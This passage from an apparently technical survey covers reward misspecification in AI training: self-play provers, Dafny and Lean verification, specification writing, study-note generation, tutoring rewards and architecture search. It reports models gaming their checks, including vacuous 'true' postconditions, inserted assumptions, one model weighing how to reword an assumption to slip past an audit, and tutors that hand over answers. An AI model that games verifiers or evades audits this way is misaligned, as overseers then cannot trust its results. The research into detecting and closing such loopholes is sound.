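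However, the conjecturer made statements harder mostly by making them longer and more complicated. In group theory, where $e$ is the element that leaves others unchanged, an early conjecture was $e=e$. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof, at nine steps, was that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. Poesia and colleagues blame the fixed library, because Minimo can't store earlier theorems and use them in new proofs. The difficulty measure probably contributes too. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a long, dull proof can count as harder than a short, clever one. This is a specification error, because even with a better search the measure would not distinguish depth from length.

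Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025) starts from a pretrained language model instead. As Onda and colleagues describe it, the conjecturer learns to write statements that the current prover can barely prove, and the prover trains on the proofs it finds. STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on particular topics, even though they started from varied theorems. STP also relies on hand-designed "elegance filters" to remove needlessly complicated statements.

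### When self-play can keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse whether a conjecturer and a prover can keep expanding the set of theorems they prove. They treat theorems as points in an infinite graph. An edge joins two theorems only if every prover in the class under study succeeds on both about equally often. A prover that has learned one theorem is therefore nearly as good at its neighbours.

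In their simplest algorithm, the conjecturer takes random steps along the edges, and the prover trains on the theorems it reaches. Their main result needs a condition on the graph. For a walk that picks each neighbour with equal probability, there must be some constant $\kappa>0$ such that every finite set of theorems $A$ satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in A}\deg(x)$$

Here $|\partial A|$ is the number of edges leading out of the set, and $\deg(x)$ is the number of edges at theorem $x$. If the prover's training error also stays below $1/(2\kappa^2)$, the number of theorems it can prove with at least a fixed success rate grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

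The condition requires every set of known theorems to have a number of exits proportional to its size. An endlessly branching tree satisfies it, but a single chain of theorems doesn't, because a stretch of any length has only two exits. The result doesn't show that real mathematics branches this much from a prover's point of view.

Exponential growth could also consist entirely of variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems within $\tau$ steps of those the prover knows. Two provers might each know six theorems, but if one prover's theorems lie in a single cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second prover has more within reach. To encourage this, they score a distribution $D$ of training theorems by

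$$\mathrm{Div}_\tau(D)=\left(\sum_x\frac{(D^\top P^\tau)(x)^2}{\pi(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The term $(D^\top P^\tau)(x)$ is the probability of being at theorem $x$ after starting from $D$ and taking $\tau$ random steps. For the walk above, the weight $\pi(x)$ is the number of edges at $x$. The score is high when the walk ends up spread over many theorems. The improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximize this score.

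Neither version is rewarded for the prover's solve rate, so the theory doesn't cover what happens when a conjecturer is trained on that reward for a long time.

### A long run of self-play

Bailey and colleagues studied this case with a system called Self-Guided Self-Play. Their aim was to solve as many as possible of the 3,323 Lean problems, which range from school to undergraduate level. The prover, the conjecturer and a judge of quality all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. In each round:

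1. The prover tries every target problem eight times.
2. For each target it has never solved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes a simpler, related statement.
3. The prover tries each of these new statements eight times.
4. The prover trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems where at most half of the attempts succeeded. The conjecturer trains with REINFORCE on the reward below.

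If $s$ is the share of the eight attempts that succeed on a new statement, the full reward, with the quality score and the cutoff for easy statements, is

$$R=R_{\text{judge}}\times\begin{cases}0&\text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of its batch}\\1-s&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The judge rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy of the premises as 0 or 1. It combines them as

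$$R_{\text{judge}}=\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of targets that the prover had solved at least once, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the number of outputs generated so far, $R_0$ is the initial share, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher with self-play than with the best plain reinforcement learning baseline, which trained the prover on the targets alone. Self-play also overtook STP after about a million generations.

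Self-play solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved, but it had 8 million generations, against 4 million for the plain method. After 200 rounds, the small prover had also solved more targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model, but it had made 1,600 attempts at each target, while the large model made four. These figures show how the training behaves over a long run and are only weak evidence of how capable AI provers can become.

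### Conjectures without a judge

When Bailey and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only the solve rate, the conjecturer drifted towards statements made of many clauses joined by "or". The share of conjectures with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. For a target theorem about the sides of a triangle, the conjecturer trained with the judge eventually posed a version that assumes an order for the side lengths, which is a useful case to solve first. Without the judge, it turned the same theorem into a convoluted set of alternatives.

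The version without the judge produced many more solvable problems for the prover to train on, but the prover solved fewer targets. The fitted ceiling was 65.5% without the judge and 67.1% with it.

Bailey and colleagues don't explain why "or" in particular became dominant. A likely reason is that "A or B or C" is true as soon as one clause is true. Adding clauses makes it more likely that a proof exists, but the prover still has to find a clause it can prove. Such statements could easily have the middling success rates that earn the highest reward.

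This is mainly a specification error, because the reward leaves out whether a statement helps with the target. The prover does fail on these statements some of the time, so measuring its success rate more accurately wouldn't lower their reward. The difficulty may still be a solver quirk if another prover could easily prove the same statements.

The benefit of the judge is less certain than the change in the conjectures. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points, not much less than the 1.6-point gap. A real benefit is more plausible, though, because the version with the judge was ahead throughout the run. The fall in "or" statements is also weak evidence for the judge's quality, since the rubric gives zero to conclusions with several unrelated alternatives. Bailey and colleagues had written the rubric after checking conjectures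 from a test run for flaws. The solve rate on targets is a better measure because the judge plays no part in measuring it.

Even without the judge, self-play clearly beat plain reinforcement learning. Two other variations help explain why:

- **Frozen conjecturer.** A conjecturer that never trains can't exploit its reward. This version beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than the trained conjecturer without a judge. The prover soon mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen model posed, and the supply of useful ones shrank. Training on a flawed reward was better than not training the conjecturer at all.
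- **No target.** In this version there was no judge either, and the conjecturer wrote theorems without seeing an unsolved problem. It produced plenty of hard but solvable statements, and the result was no better than plain reinforcement learning. Showing the conjecturer a target therefore seems to have mattered more than the judge.

The prover's own training can also leave the conjecturer without a reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, it lost most of its randomness and proved a given statement in nearly all of its eight attempts or in none. Both outcomes earn the conjecturer nothing, so it stopped learning, and self-play reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. The reward thus depends on how varied the prover's attempts are as well as how capable it is, just as the number of attempts affects which success rate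 earns the most. Training only on problems that the prover solved at most half the time kept its randomness stable.

### Programs that meet weak specifications

In verified code generation, too, a program earns its reward when the proof search succeeds. With a sound verifier, a bad program can earn full reward only if the specification is flawed.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write the missing code in programming problems that came with Dafny specifications. The reward included partial credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify, and its average on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems over the course of training. They had become short and repetitive, and some had little to do with the task.

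For a problem about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program always returned 0. For a problem about farmland, the specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the program just called it. Tan calls this specification hacking. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, so the errors were in the specifications. Five problems are too few to tell how much of the reward came from such programs.

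Tan next used a language model to rate the tasks in a larger collection on how well the specification matched the problem, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Filtering left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. On these, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Closing loopholes can't fully explain the lower reward, because the filter also removed the easiest tasks. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

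### When the policy writes the specification

Weak specifications are even easier to exploit when the policy writes them. In this task, the policy receives a finished program and has to write a specification of what it does. The verifier checks that the program satisfies the specification but can't detect omissions, so the policy can pass by writing the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies.

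*Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) found that rewarding verification alone raised the share of specifications that passed while their quality fell. The model wrote trivial conditions, which exploit a specification error, and left out clauses that the verifier couldn't prove, which is partly a response to the solver gap. As the paper notes, the verifier sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification, and small changes to a program can decide whether an SMT solver succeeds. The model loses its verification reward if it includes even one true clause that the solver can't prove, so it gets more reward by leaving the clause out. A better solver would remove that penalty, but the reward would still give the model no reason to include the clause.

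Their remedy compares the new specification with a reference. Write $\mathrm{Pre}$ for the conditions on the inputs and $\mathrm{Post}$ for the guarantees about the output. The verifier has to prove that

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\mathrm{Pre}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\big(\mathrm{Post}\Rightarrow\mathrm{Post}_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The new specification must therefore cover every input that the reference covers, and guarantee at least as much about the output. Adding this reward stopped the decline in quality, though slightly fewer specifications verified. But the comparison is itself a proof attempt, so it can fail for a good specification. Any weakness in the references, which a language model had written, also weakens the reward.

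*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a weakness. A program searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification guarantees only that any match the program reports exists, so a program that never reports a match would satisfy it. A model trained with the comparison added a guarantee that the program finds any match in the first position. This was enough to beat the reference and earn full reward, so the model had no incentive to cover the other positions.

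Huang and colleagues replaced the comparison with tests of the specification. They run the program on an input and replace the output with a wrong one. A good specification should reject the altered pair. Suppose the program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The table compares two specifications that both verify. Specification A covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Specification B applies the same requirement to all arrays and also requires the result to be one of the elements if the array is non-empty.

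| Input | Wrong output | A rejects it | B rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | 99 | No | No |

The reward is 0.05 if the answer contains readable code, plus 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of tests it rejects. An answer gets zero if it changes the program, assumes a fact without proof, or contains a vacuous condition, such as a guarantee of "true" or a requirement that no input can meet. Without the rule against vacuous conditions, a vacuous specification that verified would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but didn't verify would earn 0.20.

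Verification catches specifications that rule out correct outputs, and the tests catch specifications that accept wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from the training of a small model, the share of tests rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting the correct ones too. When they removed the tests from training instead, the share rejected fell to 19.1%.

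On a set of harder programs not used in training, their 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of tests, compared with 17.6% for a model trained by comparison to reference specifications. That measure favours their method, since the same procedure generated the tests for training and evaluation. But their model also did better on the criterion used to train the other model, matching or beating the reference specification in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 3.0%.

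The tests bring back the risk of a policy exploiting a solver quirk, which plain verification avoids. They search for wrong behaviour that the specification allows, and a specification earns more reward when that search fails. A policy could learn to write specifications that reject the kinds of wrong output that the test writer, a language model, tends to choose, but miss other errors.

### Audits that outrank the verifier

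A policy that can edit the whole file has more direct ways to cheat. It can weaken the specification or insert an assumption, which is a line that makes the verifier accept a fact without proof. If the assumed fact is false, any other statement can be proved from it. These are specification errors too, because the verifier correctly checks the problem in the edited file.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, added an audit that can overrule the verifier. One part extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. The other looks for assumptions and similar constructs that the model has added. The score is

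$$\text{score}=\Omega-\mathbb{1}[\text{specification altered}]-3\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{assumption added}]+2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{verified and audit passed}]$$

where $\Omega$ is the weighted share of the required facts that the verifier could prove. The penalties put the possible outcomes in this order:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, no cheating | 0 to 1 |
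| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Relies on an added assumption | −2 or less |

With partial credit, a 35-billion-parameter model went from solving 66.1% to 93.5% of held-out Dafny problems that required it to write both code and proof. With a reward for complete proofs only, it reached 71.0%. A pass-or-fail reward can't rank attempts at a problem when they all fail.

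Partial credit also gives a model new ways to exploit the reward. It could earn credit for the loop invariant "true", which is trivial to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the list of facts to prove before the model starts. For tasks where the model writes only the hints, they also test whether its hints imply those in a reference proof. At first they inserted the reference invariants into the model's loops as extra invariants. Programs with only vacuous hints then passed most of these tests, because a verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants while checking that each one persists. Inserting the reference invariants as separate assertions cut this pass rate by about two thirds.

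Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. By the end of training, the failure rate was near zero for the largest model on Dafny problems. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model deduced this and inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. The audit imposed the penalty, and on its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

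The comparison of specifications is thorough because the correct one is known. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the search for assumptions depends on a list of forbidden constructs. A falling failure rate therefore shows only that the model stopped using the constructs on the list, and it could still be using others that the list omits.

Ma and colleagues count a solver timeout as a failure. The limit is 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, a verifier for Python. A correct program whose proof takes longer doesn't earn the verification bonus, so training favours programs that are quick to verify.

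Their Python problems show that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the real goal is met. Each pairs a bug report or feature request from a software project with a formal model of the required behaviour. The trained model wrote a verified program for every held-out problem. In another experiment, it also had to change the project's actual code, and training rewarded both parts. At best, 88.1% of the programs verified, while 72.5% of the code changes passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The proof covered only the separate program, and nothing required the project's code to match it.

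## Rewards from training or fitting a model on each sample

Study notes that help one student may do nothing for another, whereas Lean accepts a valid proof no matter who wrote it. A reward for study notes therefore has to measure how much a particular model would improve if it were trained on them.

Call the model that trains on the sample the student. Write $w$ for its weights, $w'(x,s)$ for its weights after training on sample $x$ with settings $s$, and $m$ for its score on some test. The reward is

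$$r(x,s)=m\big(w'(x,s)\big)-m(w)$$

*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) calls this difference learning progress. An earlier kind of reward paid a teacher for getting its student to a target score as quickly as possible, which gives little information about any single lesson. Learning progress is negative whenever a lesson makes the student worse, and in the paper's experiments it produced better teachers. Over a course of lessons that takes the weights from $w_0$ to $w_n$, the intermediate scores cancel:

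$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[m(w_t)-m(w_{t-1})\big]=m(w_n)-m(w_0)$$

Rewarding each lesson separately therefore still rewards the teacher for the student's total progress.

A more thorough search for a failing input or a proof brings the returned value closer to the true optimum, but training a student harder on its notes may not make the reward more accurate, because the student may just memorize them. How much the student would improve by training on the notes is defined only once someone chooses the student, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The measured progress is real for that choice but may not carry over to other students or other ways of training them.

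### Study notes for a language model

Zweiger and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter language model for writing notes from which a copy of itself could learn. They call the method SEAL. It ran for two rounds, each with these steps:

1. The policy reads 50 short passages and writes five lists of implications for each.
2. For each list, a copy of the policy trains on it together with the passage.
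3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run three times with different random seeds, and the list's score is the average accuracy.
5. The policy trains to imitate the best-scoring list for each passage, a choice that favours lucky lists as well as good ones.

Step 5 uses filtered imitation. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but found training unstable, for reasons they don't explain. Filtered imitation follows the same gradient as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for imitated samples and 0 for all others, except that it doesn't subtract an average reward. It can therefore make good samples more likely, but it never directly makes bad ones less likely.

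They tested the result on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one version, a fresh copy of the model trained on each passage, as when computing the reward. In the other, a single copy trained on all 200 passages together.

| What the student trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and notes from the untrained policy | 39.7% | 41.0% |
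| Passage and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes from the trained policy | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%, slightly above what the much larger GPT-4.1 achieved.

The 200-passage run tests transfer, since the policy had been rewarded only for single-passage training. Its advantage over the untrained policy's notes shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. With 974 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so some of the remaining 2.8 could be chance, although using the same questions for both policies reduces the uncertainty. GPT-4.1's notes were almost the best for single passages but less useful than the untrained policy's notes for 200, so the ranking of note-writers depends on how the student trains.

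It isn't clear which part of the change lowered the scores. Zweiger and colleagues attribute the lower scores with 200 passages to updates for one passage interfering with what the student learned from another. But the student also received five lists per passage instead of one, trained for three epochs instead of ten, and used batches of eight documents instead of one.

The two runs also split the notes differently. In the single-passage run, each line was a separate training document and the batch size was one, so a list with twice as many lines gave the student twice as many weight updates. In the 200-passage run, each list was one document, so extra lines didn't add updates. If the policy had learned to write longer lists partly because they produced more updates, its advantage would shrink in this way.

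There is some evidence that length mattered. The notes that Zweiger and colleagues show as an example grew dramatically during training, so they tried asking for longer notes in the prompt. They also tried other formats:

| The prompt asks for | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
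| A few rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt did. But length doesn't explain everything, because training helped with all five prompts, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and the untrained policy did worse when asked for a very long list than for a long one. The policy seems to have learned to write longer, more useful lists.

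The reward also doesn't penalize forgetting, because each quiz covers only the passage the student has just studied. When Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. More careful fine-tuning might reduce the forgetting, but the reward would still be misspecified, because it gives the policy no credit for writing notes that preserve old knowledge.

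### Training settings as the sample

In the experiment on visual puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter policy saw a few examples of a puzzle and chose how to train a copy of itself on them, instead of writing notes. It set four switches that controlled whether to add altered examples, such as rotated or resized ones. It also chose the learning rate, the number of epochs, and whether the copy should learn to predict every token or just the answer. The reward was 1 if the trained copy solved a new instance of the puzzle and 0 otherwise.

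Zweiger and colleagues trained the policy on 11 puzzles with 15 choices each. They then sampled five choices for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before training.

The eight puzzles were selected to be ones this small model could solve with a good configuration, and a single configuration designed by people solved them all. The policy could therefore succeed by learning one good configuration and repeating it for every puzzle. Learning how the solver behaves is a legitimate goal here, because the policy's job is to choose solver settings. But the result doesn't show that the policy can adapt those settings to each puzzle.

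Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the policy write its own instructions for the notes and choose training settings. The best version scored 45.1% on the single-passage task, compared with 50.3% for the human-written "rewrite" prompt. The policy's instructions quickly became similar. Showing it the best and worst earlier instructions helped for a while, but could also speed up this loss of variety. These scores aren't comparable with those of Zweiger and colleagues, because Cheong and colleagues used a newer model and left the original passage out of the training data.

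### The influence of one training step

A full fine-tuning run for every sample is expensive, and a teacher that writes thousands of training examples needs a score for each one. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, shortened the inner fit to a single step. Let $L_{\text{ref}}(w)$ be the student's loss on a fixed set of reference examples, and let $w'_x$ be its weights after one update on example $x$. The influence of the example is

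$$I(x)=L_{\text{ref}}(w)-L_{\text{ref}}(w'_x)$$

An example with positive influence makes the student better at predicting the reference answers, and one with negative influence makes it worse.

The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote about 10,000 instructions with answers. Li and colleagues measured the influence of each on a student that had already trained on 1,000 examples. They paired instructions that the teacher had written for the same prompt, one with positive influence and one with negative. They then used direct preference optimization on these pairs to make the teacher more likely to write instructions like the positive one. The teacher wrote 10,000 new examples, and a student trained on those from scratch.

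A judge then compared the trained teacher's student with a student that had learned from the untrained teacher. With a correction for answer length, the trained teacher's student won 54.9% of the comparisons after one round and 56.8% after a second. A student that learned from GPT-4o's examples won 55.0%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the trained teacher's student rose from 6.49 to 7.09 over two rounds, while GPT-4o's student scored 5.92. Results on most tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little.

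One-step influence is a rough proxy for the student's ability after training on all the examples. It scores each example as if the student saw it alone. A thousand near-copies of a useful example would all score well, even though most would add nothing once the student had learned from a few. Li and colleagues removed instructions that were too similar. They also found that the share of examples with positive influence fell as the student trained, so a score from the start of training becomes less accurate later.

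Two comparisons suggest that the teacher learned something useful anyway. When Li and colleagues replaced influence with a quality rating from GPT-4o, the win rate after one round was 53.4%, and when they used the student's training loss on each example, a crude measure of difficulty, it was 52.3%. Influence did slightly better than both. The second comparison, which changed the student, is stronger evidence. A teacher trained on the influence scores of a 1.1-billion-parameter student also wrote better examples for four other students, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from four different developers. These students should not have benefited if the teacher had learned only the peculiarities of the small model.

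### Teaching and telling

A conversation can also change what a language model can do without changing its weights, because the model can use whatever is still in its context. A tutor can therefore be trained with a frozen student, which attempts a problem before and after the conversation. The tutor's reward is the student's improvement.

If the test repeats the problem that the tutor and student discussed, and the student can still read the tutor's messages, the tutor's best strategy is to state the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) reports that an earlier system, TutorRL, measured learning this way and needed a penalty for revealing answers, which then worked against the learning reward. Macina and colleagues instead give the student a new problem that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. They also hide everything the tutor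 wrote during the test, leaving only the student's own messages.

If the student solves the new problem with probability $p_{\text{pre}}$ before the conversation and $p_{\text{post}}$ after it, the gain is

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}&\text{if }p_{\text{post}}>p_{\text{pre}}\\[2ex]p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each probability is estimated from 16 attempts. Dividing the gain by $1-p_{\text{pre}}$ expresses it as a share of the possible improvement, so progress on hard problems counts as much as progress on easy ones.

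These changes should make it useless for the tutor to tell the student the answer, since the student can't see it during the test and it wouldn't fit the new problem. Macina and colleagues still had to add two conditions, that the tutor must not say anything false and must not hand over the solution. A language model judges each condition as pass or fail, and failing either replaces the reward with a fixed penalty. To see what each part did, they trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part missing at a time. The last column shows how often an independent scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's.

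| Training reward | Gain on new problems | Conversations that hand over the solution | Preferred to a human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No pass-or-fail conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's messages visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| No new problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations ended before they were complete. The gain is nearly the same in every row, although the tutors behave very differently. The student improves by about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it into its own messages. Telling therefore no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either, so training doesn't discourage it. Pan gave a similar explanation for catastrophic overfitting in classifiers.

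The measured gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. Two small tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still achieved gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the competent tutors' gains were all between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues therefore judge teaching quality by outside benchmarks. In their experiment with missing parts, they ran each version only once, so small differences between the rows may not be reliable.

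The length of the test also affected how the tutor taught. A tutor with 27 billion parameters increased the share of its moves that asked students to justify their reasoning from 9.0% to 21.8%, but it stopped assigning independent work altogether. Practising alone helps students over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to keep the tutor from benefiting by giving away the answer. A checker blocks any message that contains the final answer before the student sees it. The student then sends a scripted complaint, and the tutor loses a turn. Most of the simulated students also prefer a particular way of learning, such as comparing two approaches or breaking the problem into steps. A second checker blocks messages that don't suit this preference, so the tutor has to infer it from the complaints.

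The students solved 36% of the problems without help, 48.6% after lessons from the untrained tutor, and 69.0% after lessons from the trained one. For three kinds of student not used in the tutor's training, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 65.1%. These students had the same underlying model, so the result shows transfer to students with new preferences, but not to students built on a different model. On MathTutorBench, an outside benchmark, the average teaching score rose from 52.5% to 79.2%. In a separate comparison, high school teachers preferred the trained tutor's replies in 79.6% of judgments, excluding ties.

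Xu and colleagues found that adding a penalty for blocked messages lowered the MathTutorBench score, to 70.6% with a small penalty and 66.0% with a larger one. Penalties were essential in Macina and colleagues' system, but Xu and colleagues' system discourages telling students the answer even without a penalty, because a blocked answer never reaches the student and so can't help with the test. The two penalties also cover different things. Xu and colleagues' version penalizes a tutor for guessing a student's preferences wrongly, which it can hardly avoid in its first few messages.

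Xu and colleagues' test is the easier one to exploit because it uses the same problem as the lesson, the student can reread every message that passed the checkers, and the tutor may give partial solutions. A tutor could demonstrate every step except the last and still get credit for teaching. The benchmark and the teachers' judgments are better evidence that the tutor learned to teach, although neither measured whether any person learned from it.

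### Explanations that help another model predict

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability, and they call a second model that makes the predictions the simulator. Like the tutored student, the simulator adapts by reading, so no weights have to change for each sample.

The equivalent of telling is an explanation that contains the answer. "I chose B because B is correct" lets the simulator predict B perfectly without learning anything about why. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) trains a model with REINFORCE on a reward that subtracts this effect. If the model gives answer $\hat y$ to question $q$ with explanation $e$, the reward is

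$$r=\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid q,e)-(1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y\mid e)$$

The first term is the probability the simulator assigns to the model's answer given the question and the explanation. The second is the probability it assigns given only the explanation. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, an explanation that states the answer gets a reward of about 0, because both probabilities are close to 1. If the probability is 0.9 with the question and 0.3 without it, the reward is 0.3.

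The reward for an easy question can be 0.3 without any explanation, because the simulator may reach 0.9 from the question alone and 0.3 by guessing. This doesn't affect which explanations training favours as long as only the explanations change, since the simulator's success without an explanation is the same for every explanation of a given question. The paper meets this condition because it doesn't train the model's answers to agree with the simulator.

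The condition fails when training also changes the model's behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to follow the rules they state by adjusting the explanations, the behaviour or both. Training the behaviour raised the accuracy score of a predictor that never saw the stated rules from 73.0 to 78.5, while training only the explanations raised it to 73.2. The paper attributes this to vague rules, which push the model towards generic good behaviour that anyone could predict. It therefore credits an explanation only for behaviour that was not predictable without it, because otherwise the model would be rewarded for becoming more generic.

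Simulatability can also be tested on other inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a model's explanation for one question and then guessed its answers to related ones. Leaking the answer to the original question helps little in this test. The plausibility of the explanations did not correlate with how well they supported these guesses, so training a model to produce explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

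Using a language model instead of people makes such a reward affordable but less reliable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language-model simulators can bypass the explanation. A simulator that can answer the question itself may predict the other model's answer correctly without using the explanation.

### Architecture search and early stopping

In neural architecture search, each sample is a network design, and the inner problem is to train that network. Methods after Zoph and Le's saved time by scoring candidates long before training converged. Some trained each candidate for only a few epochs, while others adjusted the designs and the weights at the same time, so no single design got much training.

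Such a score favors a network that learns quickly, even if a slower one would end up more accurate. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, looked for signs of this in five well-known designs. The search methods behind them design a cell, a small module that the full network repeats many times. The paper measures a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path through it. Its width depends on how many of its internal nodes take input directly from outside the cell. All five cells were close to the widest and shallowest that the search could have produced.

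To find out whether this shape explained fast learning, they randomly rewired the cells, kept the operations the same, and trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For DARTS, one of the five, the original cell learned fastest and most steadily, and the narrower and deeper the variant, the slower it learned. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to learn at all. When they kept the wiring and changed the operations instead, the networks learned about as fast as the originals, so the advantage came from the connections.

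They also give a theoretical reason, using simplified cells with only linear operations. In the widest cell, each node applies its own weight matrix directly to the input. In the narrowest, the nodes form a chain, so node $i$ receives the input after $i-1$ other matrices have transformed it. Let $\lambda_j$ be the largest eigenvalue of matrix $j$. If $L_i$ limits how fast the gradient for node $i$ can change in the wide cell, the corresponding limit in the chain is

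$$\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda_j\Big)L_i$$

If every $\lambda_j$ is 2, the limit for the fourth node is eight times higher. A gradient that changes quickly is a less reliable guide to the next step, so training must go more slowly. With eigenvalues like these, the limit on gradient noise is also much higher for the chain than for the wide cell.

Shu and colleagues then trained the cells to convergence, which amounts to using a better solver. On CIFAR-10, they compared each popular design with 13 randomly rewired versions. The originals did better than most of these versions, but all except one did worse than at least one of them. In a second test, they rewired each of the five designs to be as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered the error for all five on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. It raised the error for four of the five on CIFAR-10, by at most 0.15 points, and for all five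 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

This is the clearest early example of a search learning a solver quirk. Scores from early in training consistently favoured wide, shallow cells, but the final accuracy of those cells depended on the dataset. The evidence for the cause is indirect because Shu and colleagues didn't repeat a search with fully trained candidates to see whether it would produce deeper cells. The quirk did little harm. Networks that learned quickly usually ended up accurate too, so the searches lost only a fraction of a point of accuracy.

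### Research ideas as samples

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) extended this approach from network designs to research ideas in general. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter language model, read a training program and proposed an improvement in ordinary language. A second model, the executor, turned the idea into code, and the modified program then trained a network for a fixed time. In one task, the program trained a small model to solve maths problems, and the reward was the model's accuracy. In the other, it trained a small language model from scratch, and the reward was 1 divided by the final loss. An idea earned 0 if its code failed to run.

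During early development, several ideas changed the program in ways that gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues prevented this form of cheating by making the final test supply one word at a time.

The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 for maths and from 0.194 to 0.246 for language modelling. The best reward in each batch fluctuated without improving. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 language modelling ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end, after 68 rounds. One replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

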